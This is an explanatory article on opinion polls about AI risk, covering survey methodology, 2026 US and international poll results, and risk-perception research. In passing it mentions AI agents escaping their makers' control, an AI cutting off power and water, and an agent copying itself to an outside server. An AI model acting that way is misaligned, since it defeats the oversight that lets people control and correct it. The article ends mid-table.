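# Which AI Risks the Public Fears, and How Polling Choices Shape What Policymakers Conclude

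## What a poll about AI risk measures

Opinion polls on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) measure how the public views the harms that AI systems might do. Polling firms, universities, governments and think tanks run these polls, and policymakers read them. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) points to US government strategy documents that frequently cite survey results, and to a similar influence on AI policy in Britain. Polls in 2026 find large majorities worried about AI, but the harms that worry people most, and the sense in which they are "worried", depend a good deal on what the pollster asked.

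The two main ways pollsters find respondents are probability samples and opt-in panels. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys.

### Catastrophe, job loss and misuse

Most of the fears that pollsters ask about fall into three groups. AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of mass death or human extinction, however it comes about. For example, a system might escape its makers' control and cut off power and water across whole continents. Job loss means people losing work to AI, as when an insurer replaces forty claims clerks with software. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, as when a swindler clones a young woman's voice from a video and phones her father for bail money.

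The groups overlap. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen and kills a hundred million people has both misused AI and caused a catastrophe, so a respondent with that scenario in mind could choose either group. If the pollster allows only one answer, some fear of catastrophe will be counted as fear of misuse. The three groups also don't cover every fear. Tahaei and colleagues describe a survey of 10,000 people in eight countries in which participants feared job loss and serious threats to humanity, but also social isolation, which belongs to none of the groups.

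### Five measurements under one name

A headline about what the public "fears" can rest on any of five measurements. Concern is how worried people say they are when an interviewer names a risk. Judged likelihood is how likely they think it is to happen, and judged severity is how bad they think it would be if it did. Priority is how high they rank the risk against other problems. Policy support is whether they would back a particular law or rule.

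These need not move together, even in one sensible person. Ruth, an invented respondent, is 54 and does the accounts for a small chain of garden centres. To measure likelihood, the interviewer asks her to estimate the chance that, in the next twenty years, a catastrophe kills everyone, software takes her own job, or a swindler with a cloned voice rings somebody in her family, with a separate estimate for each.

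| | Catastrophe | Job loss | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Very worried | Somewhat worried | Somewhat worried |
| Likelihood | 2% | 50% | 95% |
| Severity | The end of everything | A bad few years | Some lost savings |
| Priority among ten national problems | 10th | 4th | 7th |
| Policy | Opposes a halt to AI research | Opposes a tax on automation | Supports compulsory labels on AI-made audio and video |

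Catastrophe ranks first for concern and severity, misuse for likelihood and policy, and job loss for priority. Ruth's answers are consistent with each other. Catastrophe frightens her because it would kill her grandchildren. She ranks it last among national problems because she cannot see what her member of parliament would do about it, and she opposes a halt to research because she expects other countries to continue theirs.

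An analyst also could not work out one row of the table from the others. Ruth's 2% multiplied by a world population of about eight billion gives an expected toll of 160 million deaths. By that arithmetic, catastrophe should top any list of national problems, but she ranks it tenth.

Polls about AI rarely ask about emotions such as fear. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies about AI from 2014 to 2023. They report that 88% of the questions dealt with what people know, believe or judge, 7% with behaviour and only 4% with feelings. "How worried are you?" arguably fits more than one category, since a person can answer it by reporting a feeling or a judgment that the matter deserves worry. Dreksler and colleagues also warn against inferring behaviour from opinion, because people may not intend to use an AI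 application they support and may never act on their objections to one they oppose.

### How a respondent arrives at an answer

Ruth probably did not have fifteen answers ready before the interview. *The psychology of survey response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) sets out the usual account of how people produce such answers, which has four steps. The respondent understands the question, recalls relevant material, forms a judgment from it, and fits that judgment to the options offered. Effortmark's *Book review* lists the smaller operations within each step. Suppose, for example, that the interviewer asks, "How concerned are you that AI could cause human extinction: very, somewhat, not very, or not at all?"

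To understand a poll question, people have to connect its key terms to concepts, which is hard with "AI". Ruth may think of the chatbot on her phone, a robot, or the program that rejected her nephew's job application. Dreksler and colleagues note that some people connect AI with robotics and that experts themselves disagree about what counts as AI. They also cite a 2018 survey in which people gave similar answers about which products used "AI" and which used "robots", so it is less clear how much this matters in practice. Researchers can find out how people interpret a question by testing it on some of them first, but in 38 of the 44 survey papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, participants gave no feedback at the design stage.

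Next, Ruth recalls a film, a headline about a scientist's warning, and an afternoon when the chatbot got a tax rule badly wrong. She fills in details she has forgotten, then combines all this into a judgment, shaped most by what came to mind easily. Finally, she must choose between "very" and "somewhat", with nothing to tell her where one ends and the other begins, and she may edit her answer before giving it. Researchers can detect such editing when they have records to check answers against. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of research on survey answers that reflect little real opinion, cites people who overstate how often they vote and understate bankruptcy and drunken driving. Researchers can't check Ruth's answer this way, because there is no record of how much she worries.

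There is little direct evidence that people go through the four steps in order. The model is more useful as a list of points where a person's answer can change even though their outlook stays the same.

The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman put most of the weight on recall. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people have no settled attitude at the level of detail a survey demands. They carry a mixture of "considerations", meaning reasons to favour one side of an issue or the other. The theory has three axioms:

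1. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
2. They answer by averaging whichever considerations are salient at that moment.
3. Which ones are salient is partly chance, though recent thoughts have an advantage.

As a simplified example, suppose that 70% of the considerations in every respondent's mind favour worry about AI, 30% favour the opposite, and each person answers from the first one that comes to mind. A poll will show about 70% worried, and so will a repeat with the same people a month later, so opinion will appear unchanged. But the chance that any one person gives different answers in the two polls is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The results would look the same if 70% of the public were firmly worried, 30% were firmly not, and nobody changed their answer. Pollsters can distinguish these two cases only by interviewing the same people more than once and comparing each person's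 answers.

When researchers do ask the same people again, many answers change. Zaller and Feldman present two questions from a 1980 American election study, one on relations with Russia and one on government services. Only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer when asked again six months later, and about 30% would have done so by chance alone. They also describe a teacher who in May 1987 emphatically wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman think different considerations had come to the teacher's mind, not that the teacher had changed sides.

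To examine the considerations directly, Zaller and Feldman used a study in which interviewers asked people about three policy issues and had them say what was on their minds. When people described their thoughts just after answering, between 36% and 48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. When interviewers made them stop and think before answering, about 75% did. People's thoughts also correlated with their answers, at an average of about 0.70 for remarks made afterwards and 0.40 for remarks made beforehand. The higher figure may be inflated, since people who have just taken a position might be defending it. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to coding errors, and they concede that the correlations alone do not show that the thoughts caused the answers.

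Twenty years later, Zaller still thought the sampling model was sound but was less sure that it covered the opinions that matter most. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reappraisal of his 1992 book, Zaller (2012) argues that some firm and consequential opinions barely show up in polls. For example, President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would turn him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no commitment that deep, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. Polls can also overstate opinions, because people repeat their party's line to an interviewer but give it little weight when they vote. So a low priority for AI in a poll is weak evidence that voters would forgive a disaster, and high support for an AI law is weak evidence that they would punish anyone who voted against it.

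### Opinions about a law that never existed

Zaller's respondents at least have considerations to draw on, but the political scientist Philip Converse had earlier concluded that many respondents have no opinion at all. Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960 changed their answers so erratically that he thought many of them were choosing more or less at random, out of politeness or to hide their ignorance. An answer made up on the spot, with no prior opinion behind it, is called a non-attitude. Critics replied that vague questions could produce the same instability in people with real attitudes, and with genuine issues it is hard to tell who is right.

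In an experiment in the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented. According to Smith, 33% took a side. Sturgis and Smith (2010) recount in *Fictitious issues revisited* that the share fell to around one in ten when interviewers first gave people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion.

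British results are lower. In *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, Jones reports that when the polling firm YouGov asked a British sample about the Act, 9% were for repeal and 9% against. Sturgis and Smith asked about two imaginary bills in 2006, and 15% took a side on a "Monetary Control Bill" and 11% on an "Agricultural Trade Bill". They had offered a middle option, "neither support nor oppose", and suspect that many people chose it to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bills.

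The answers still followed patterns. Twice as many people supported the Monetary Control Bill as opposed it, and Labour voters were significantly more likely than others to back the Agricultural Trade Bill, perhaps because they thought it was about aid to poor countries. Smith reconstructs the reasoning from an American study that asked about a real but obscure Monetary Control Act. People wanted to curb inflation and supported the act because they guessed from its name that it would do so, though it actually dealt with bank regulation. Such an answer is evidence of what the person thinks about inflation rather than about the act. *The causes of no opinion responses to attitude measures in surveys* (2002) offers a fairly generous reading of opinions formed on the spot, which is that they presumably still reflect the beliefs people used to form them.

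Sturgis and Smith found that people who knew more about politics were less likely to offer an opinion on the imaginary bills, while people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to. People can also hold strong views about an issue's importance while knowing very little about it. In a 1978 Gallup poll that Smith discusses, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was, yet a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced. Of those who thought a balanced budget very important, 65% knew that the budget was not balanced, compared with 85% of those who thought it unimportant.

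People express non-attitudes about a new technology for much the same reasons as they do about an obscure act. They have had little time to form a view, and the name alone suggests one. Most people want dangerous technology kept safe, so a bill with "AI safety" in its title will get support from respondents who do not know what is in it. Pollsters often make this worse, since many AI surveys assume familiarity with AI instead of measuring it, as Dreksler and colleagues observe.

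Unlike the Public Affairs Act, AI exists, and growing numbers of people knowingly use it. The one-third figure from Cincinnati is therefore not an estimate of how many answers about AI reflect no real opinion, and that share must differ from question to question. Converse and his colleagues expected people to answer most consistently when a question was concrete and close to everyday life. If they were right, questions about losing one's job or getting a fraudulent phone call should draw fewer non-attitudes than questions about human extinction, and questions about the details of an AI bill should draw the most.

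## Which AI risks Americans and others say they fear

Pollsters in 2026 asked about catastrophe, misuse and job loss, but rarely in the same way. They mostly asked people how concerned they were about catastrophe or how likely they thought it was. In one prominent question about misuse, people had to choose between two dangers. When pollsters asked about jobs, they usually wanted people to predict what would happen.

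### Catastrophe

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

The headline figure of 73% combines people who were "very" concerned with those who were "somewhat" concerned. The bar was low, because they only had to be concerned that AI *could potentially* threaten survival. The 73% would include both Ruth, who put the chance of everyone dying at 2%, and someone who fully expects to die that way. Only about 2% gave no opinion, but that is weak evidence that everyone else had one, since a third of people in Cincinnati took a side on a law that did not exist.

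Two weeks earlier, Politico had published a poll with a similar question. The London firm Public First conducted it online from 13 to 15 September, asking 2,064 American adults about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, slightly less than the "about two-thirds" in the newspaper's summary. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

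Respondents had to decide what these labels meant. "Almost certain" clearly describes likelihood, but "significant" could describe either how likely an event is or how much it matters. One person might reasonably call a 3% chance of the end of humanity significant because the outcome is so serious, while another might call a 30% chance moderate.

Fewer people agree when a poll asks whether extinction is likely. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled from 29 May to 3 June said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. (The 25% in the title leaves out people who also named AI as one of their top two issues.) The three results are compatible, because a voter who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could truthfully answer "somewhat concerned" in the first poll, "moderate" risk in the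 second, and "not likely" in the third.

The September polls also followed recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves and escape their makers' control. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, had called for slower development. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people's answers are swayed by what they have thought about recently, some of the 73% may be due to the news. Quinnipiac's results are weak evidence against a large effect, since 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. But people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life.

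In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important.

### Misuse

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. More chose humans, by 52% to 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

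The 52% figure does not justify "much", because it counts the people who chose misuse and does not measure how far apart each person's two worries are. Leaving out those who did not choose, the split was about 61 to 39. Suppose that 100 people rate both dangers from 0 to 10. Sixty-one give misuse a 9 and agents an 8, and the other 39 give misuse a 2 and agents a 9. Misuse would win a forced choice by the same 61 to 39, but the average worry would be 6.3 for misuse and 8.4 for agents, so this hypothetical public would be a good deal more worried about agents. The real ratings could follow this pattern or the opposite one.

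Both options also referred to harm to "humanity", so the 52% may include people who fear catastrophic misuse, such as someone using AI to engineer a pathogen. It is therefore not the share of Americans who worry more about fraud and deepfakes than about extinction.

YouGov asked Americans about more everyday harms from technology in general. It found 84% very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance. These figures are only a rough guide to fear of AI misuse, because the question covered every kind of technology and some of the harm is not deliberate, as when a hospital loses patient records through carelessness.

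### Jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expected this to happen in the US over the next ten years, in a survey run with Bentley University. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, 5% expected more and 10% thought it would not make much difference. The Pew survey, conducted from 22 to 28 June, included 3,488 adults.

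These results are slightly odd because more people expect job losses within ten years than within twenty. Some may think that jobs will disappear and then come back. A simpler explanation is that Pew let people answer "not sure", which 14% did. Of those who gave a definite answer, about 83% (71 out of 86) expected fewer jobs, which is much closer to Gallup's figure.

Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac's March figure was 70%, though only 30% feared for their own jobs. The national figures measure how likely people think the outcome is, not how worried they are about it.

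Pew also asked about jobs in 36 other countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes widespread pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the median share expecting fewer jobs was 46%, against 9% for more jobs, 13% for little difference and 25% unsure. Each median is the middle figure among all 37 countries, and the four can come from different countries, so they do not add up to 100%.

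| Risk | Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Catastrophe | Politico, in The Express Tribune, 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
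| Catastrophe | Jain, 3,008 US registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Misuse | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | Which is more concerning, humans using AI for harm or autonomous agents | 52% humans, 33% agents |
| Job loss | Gallup, US adults, 2026 | Effect on US jobs over 10 years | 79% fewer |
| Job loss | Pew Research Center, 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June 2026 | Effect on US jobs over 20 years | 71% fewer |
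| Job loss | 37-country survey, in TechSpot, 2026 | Effect on jobs in their country over 20 years | Median 46% fewer |

### What has changed since 2021

Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The share who were more excited halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

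The overall share who were more concerned has stayed flat since 2023, but it moved in opposite directions in two age groups. Adults under 30 were the least concerned group in 2023, when 42% were more concerned, and that share rose to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47% over the same period. The other two age groups moved by three points or less.

Expectations of job loss have risen too. They rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew Research Center's polls, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026 in Gallup's, and from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 in Quinnipiac's. The levels are hard to compare across pollsters because the questions differ. But all three found a rise, so it is probably real, though its size is less certain. The two pollsters that give figures for adults under 30 found similar increases in that group, with Pew recording 12 points over two years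 and Gallup 13 points over one year.

The apparent trend also depends on the starting year. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Starting in 2025 makes it look as if opinion turned sharply against AI, when it had returned to roughly its 2023 level.

### The gap between parties

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

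More recent polls show a gap in the other direction, at least on catastrophe. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters.

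Democrats and Republicans have also split over AI as a whole. Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) includes a poll from 17 to 20 April in which 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI and 53% of Republicans had a favourable one. At most 47% of Republicans can have had an unfavourable view, so the gap was at least 14 points. Averaging these gaps would be a mistake because they compare different groups. Some liberals are not Democrats, and the Politico comparison excludes people who did not vote in 2024.

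One possible cause is that people take cues from politicians. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and his supporters may have followed him. Conservatives' worry stayed flat, so this explanation works only if his view kept it from rising. Another possible cause is that Democrats trust the government less to control AI while a Republican runs it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Both explanations could be true, and none of these polls can separate them.

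Fear of job loss divides the parties less than fear of extinction. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that people in both parties were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The poll also found little confidence in either party to manage the technology.

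### Differences between countries

In Pew's 37-country survey, people in rich countries were generally more likely to expect job losses. South Korea and Australia had the highest shares, both at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more, and in Thailand and the Philippines "not sure" was the most common answer. TechSpot suggests that people in wealthy countries expect AI to take mostly white-collar work, which is more common there.

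That may be right, but much of the difference could come from people who have no forecast. In Nigeria, only 53% gave either of the two definite answers. Within many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, and TechSpot attributes much of that gap to uncertainty among everyone else. If the same is true between countries, a low figure for "fewer jobs" reflects uncertainty more often than optimism.

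The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports a survey that seems to contradict Pew's. Concern about AI taking jobs was highest in emerging economies. The net score was +61 in the Philippines, compared with −44 in Sweden. A positive score means that worried people outnumbered the rest. The two surveys may not conflict, because this one measured concern and Pew asked for a forecast. An accountant in Stockholm might expect fewer jobs but be able to rely on generous unemployment insurance. A call-centre worker in Manila might have no idea what will happen to employment but be frightened because losing one job would ruin the family. This reading fits the survey's finding that financially insecure people were more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs.

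Americans are more concerned about AI than people in most of the countries Pew surveyed. In the United States, 52% felt more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 37% across Pew's countries. The median share who felt equally concerned and excited was 41%. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

Public First also polled people in several countries. GZERO Media reports that job displacement, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common concerns, and that many respondents described AI "taking control". So people outside the US fear catastrophe too. Worry about white-collar and entry-level jobs was especially strong in advanced economies, as in Pew's survey.

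### Why the figures do not make a ranking

The ranking of AI risks in American polls depends on which answers an analyst counts. The headline figures are 79% for job loss, 73% for catastrophe and 52% for misuse, but counting only people who are "very concerned" lowers catastrophe to 38%, below misuse. No cutoff is correct, because "somewhat concerned" has no equivalent in a question that makes people pick one of two dangers.

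In a forced choice, picking one risk means not picking the other, so the results don't show how many people fear each one. If every American were terrified of both misuse and autonomous agents, two separate questions would show 100% concern about each, but the forced choice could still come out at 52% to 33%. The 79% for jobs is a forecast, and to turn it into a measure of fear, an analyst would need to know how bad people think the losses would be. Rescaling can't make these figures comparable, because we don't know how people who were "somewhat concerned" about survival would have answered the same question about jobs.

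Polls that ask similar questions about AI can get very different answers. In a Quinnipiac poll, 34% of Americans said AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives. Only 9% told Gallup that AI does more good than harm, but 52% said it does equal amounts of each, an answer that probably drew in many people who would otherwise have leaned one way. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years, 17% expected it to be positive and 42% negative. The three questions differ in subject as well as in the answers available.

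To rank fears, a pollster has to ask the same people about all of them on the same scale. YouGov came close in its survey on technology. More people were concerned about misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%) than about children's development (79%) and government surveillance (76%), and only 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. This ranking is better evidence than one built from the headline figures, but it applies to technology in general. The items were also worded differently. Misinformation is already happening, so people only had to say whether it worried them, but the extinction item was about whether a technology *will* end the human race. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely could answer "not very concerned" to that and still be one of the 73% who worry that AI *could potentially* threaten human survival.

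## How dread and the unknown shape perceived risk

Car crashes kill and injure many more people than nuclear power does, but nuclear power often feels more dangerous. In the 1970s, psychologists developed the psychometric paradigm to study such gaps. Researchers ask people to rate many hazards on the same qualities, such as how new each one is or how much dread it causes, then check which qualities correlate with high perceived risk. If the method works for AI, it could explain why one AI risk frightens people more than another even when a pollster asks about both in the same words.

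### From ratings to a map

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked members of an Oregon civic group and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. Participants judged how risky each one was and rated it on nine qualities. The table lists these qualities, with questions that follow the wording of *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024). Its last column shows where each quality belongs on the map in Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987).

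| Quality | What people judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Whether people face the risk by choice | Dread |
| Control | Whether someone exposed to the risk can control it | Dread |
| Catastrophic potential | Whether it kills one person at a time or many at once | Dread |
| Dread | Whether people can reason about it calmly | Dread |
| Severity | How fatal the consequences are | Dread |
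| Immediacy | Whether death comes at once or later | Unknown |
| Knowledge among those exposed | Whether they know about the risk | Unknown |
| Scientific knowledge | Whether science knows about the risk | Unknown |
| Newness | Whether the risk is new or old | Unknown |

The researcher averages everyone's ratings to give each hazard one score per scale. Thirty hazards and nine scales give a table of 270 numbers, much of it repetitive because people tend to rate the same hazards as uncontrollable, dreadful and fatal. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that replaces overlapping scales with a few combined ones, called factors.

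As a small invented example, suppose that Ruth, her brother and a neighbour rate four hazards on three scales from 1 to 7. For the dread of nuclear power, Ruth gives 7, her brother 4 and the neighbour 7, so the average is 6. These are all the averages:

| | Dread | Severity | Newness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Handguns | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Food colouring | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Nuclear power | 6 | 7 | 6 |

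Dread and severity rise and fall together across the hazards, with a correlation of 0.89, and newness is uncorrelated with either. An analyst using principal component analysis, a simple relative of factor analysis, first rescales the three scales so they vary equally, then finds the weighted sum that varies most from hazard to hazard. In this table, that sum weights dread and severity equally and accounts for 63% of the variation. The largest source of variation unrelated to that sum is newness, with 33%. The analyst drops the remaining 4%, which comes from small differences between dread and severity.

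Each hazard now has two numbers instead of three, so it can be plotted on a plane. With the average of dread and severity on the horizontal axis and newness on the vertical, bicycles are at (2.5, 2), handguns at (5.5, 2), food colouring at (1.5, 6) and nuclear power at (6.5, 6). The analyst then has to name the axes. "Dread" is a reasonable name for the horizontal one, but the arithmetic shows only that the dread and severity ratings move together.

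Slovic's map covers 81 hazards and 18 qualities. Its horizontal axis is dread risk, which combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and gut-level fear. The vertical axis is unknown risk, which combines newness, delayed effects, invisibility and poor understanding. Nuclear power is high on both axes, and bicycles are low on both. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers have repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed, which the two-axis map doesn't show.

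### What dread and the unknown predict

Dread matters most for perceived risk. Slovic found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted its risks reduced and strictly regulated. Unknown risk was much less closely related to any of these.

Unknown risk is more useful for explaining how people react to accidents. A train crash can kill many people without causing much alarm beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it severely damaged the nuclear industry. Slovic argues that people treat an accident with a poorly understood technology as a sign of worse to come. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that copied itself to an outside server and did no harm might alarm the public more than a chatbot fraud that emptied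 thousands of bank accounts.

The map also suggests why laypeople and experts disagree. Of the 30 original hazards, the Oregon civic group ranked nuclear power first for risk, while risk experts ranked it 20th. The civic group ranked X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked them 7th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. Laypeople could estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but their risk rankings depended more on other qualities, such as the potential for catastrophe. So the two groups disagreed partly because they meant different things by "risk". Clahsen and colleagues suggest that the expert method of multiplying probability by magnitude is itself a specialised kind of risk perception.

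This explanation doesn't apply as well to AI catastrophe, which has no annual death toll. An AI researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely is making a forecast, as is Ruth. The researcher's forecast may be much better informed, but mortality statistics can't settle their disagreement as they might settle one about X-rays.

### Where AI falls

Hussain and colleagues collected the largest set of psychometric ratings so far, the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the sources were, and a separate group of 2,360 rated them on the nine qualities. Each source received about 150 risk ratings and 47 ratings on each quality. The article discusses the pattern across all 1,004 sources and does not give a separate position for AI. Any position would also be out of date, since they finished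 collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI and road safety, gives a rougher indication. Summarising earlier research, it describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. Novelty is part of unknown risk and lack of control is part of dread risk, so AI would be in the same corner of the map as nuclear power. This inference uses only two qualities and leaves out fatality and catastrophic potential, on which people may disagree much more.

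A single point for AI would be hard to interpret. If half the raters picture a chatbot and give it a 1 for dread, and the other half picture a machine that wipes out humanity and give it a 7, the average is 4, even though no one gave that score.

### German ratings of 71 AI scenarios

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by dividing the topic into 71 short statements about AI in the next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The researchers recruited 1,100 adults from an online panel to match the German population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely they were, how risky for them personally, how harmful to society, how useful, and how positive or negative overall if they came true. The researchers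 converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

Respondents took a median of 9.8 minutes to complete the whole survey, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings, even if the questions about personality and background took no time. Brauner and colleagues accept that they measured quick reactions rather than careful assessments. They also dropped the ratings of harm to society because these were almost interchangeable with the ratings of personal risk (a correlation of 0.93). Ruth, however, could reasonably think that automation will ruin many people's careers but not hers.

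On average, people rated the statements as fairly risky (+35), about neutral in usefulness (−5) and somewhat negative overall (−20). They also tended to rate riskier statements as less useful (correlation −0.52). The technologies themselves may not follow this pattern, because a powerful AI system could be both very useful and very dangerous. Brauner and colleagues suspect that people make the two judgments agree to avoid mixed feelings. If so, an advertisement that convinces people that AI is useful might also make them think it is safer, even if it contains no information about safety.

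*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the public's ratings with those of 119 academic AI experts who were given the same 71 statements. On average, the experts saw less risk (+19, against +35 for the public) and more benefit (+15, against −5). The paper then uses regression, a method for separating the influence of several factors, to estimate how much risk and benefit each contributed to a person's overall judgment. The weights were −0.36 for risk and 0.70 for benefit among the public, and −0.20 and 0.62 among the experts. Benefit therefore counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts.

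The experts' lower weight on risk comes from comparing people with one another. When Brauner and colleagues compared the 71 statements instead, the weights on risk were nearly the same, at −0.50 for the public and −0.48 for the experts. An expert who sees AI as risky in general is less put off by it than a layperson with the same view, but both groups rate riskier scenarios lower by about the same amount.

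The "experts" were also a mixed group. Brauner and colleagues found them through academic contacts, lists of conference speakers and recommendations. Most worked in Germany, and 11 of the 119 described their knowledge of AI as basic. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public. Small differences between the two groups on a single statement could easily be due to chance.

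| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Personal risk, public | Personal risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +91 | +68 | +78 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 | +57 | +44 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +57 | +49 | +46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | +42 | +31 |
| threatens my professional future | −18 | −28 | +15 | −13 |

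Of the items in the table, experts and the public disagree most about whether AI will destroy humanity. Both groups lean towards thinking it won't, but the experts are much more confident. The experts rated criminal misuse as both more likely and riskier than the public did. They also saw more risk in AI that favours certain groups of people (+62, against the public's +38). So the averages don't show that experts are simply calmer about AI.

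As in Quinnipiac's March poll, people saw less threat to their own jobs than to jobs in general. The Germans gave "destroys many jobs" a risk score of +49 and "threatens my professional future" only +15, although both ratings were supposed to be about risk to themselves. Part of the difference may be because 22.5% of the sample were retired.

One result is a reason to be cautious about taking these scores literally. When people rated how good or bad each development would be if it came true, misuse by criminals scored −66 and the destruction of humanity −43. Experts ranked the two in the same order, at −92 and −81. Hardly anyone can really believe that criminal misuse is worse than the end of humanity. Some people probably didn't take the premise seriously and chose something near the middle, which would pull the average towards zero. In that case, the ratings partly reflect how real a danger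 seems, even though people were asked to assume it would happen.

### Catastrophe, job loss and misuse on the two axes

Brauner and colleagues measured personal risk but not dread or newness, so the three fears' positions on Slovic's map have to be inferred from what each fear involves.

| Fear | Dread risk (inferred) | Unknown risk (inferred) | Personal risk, German public (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
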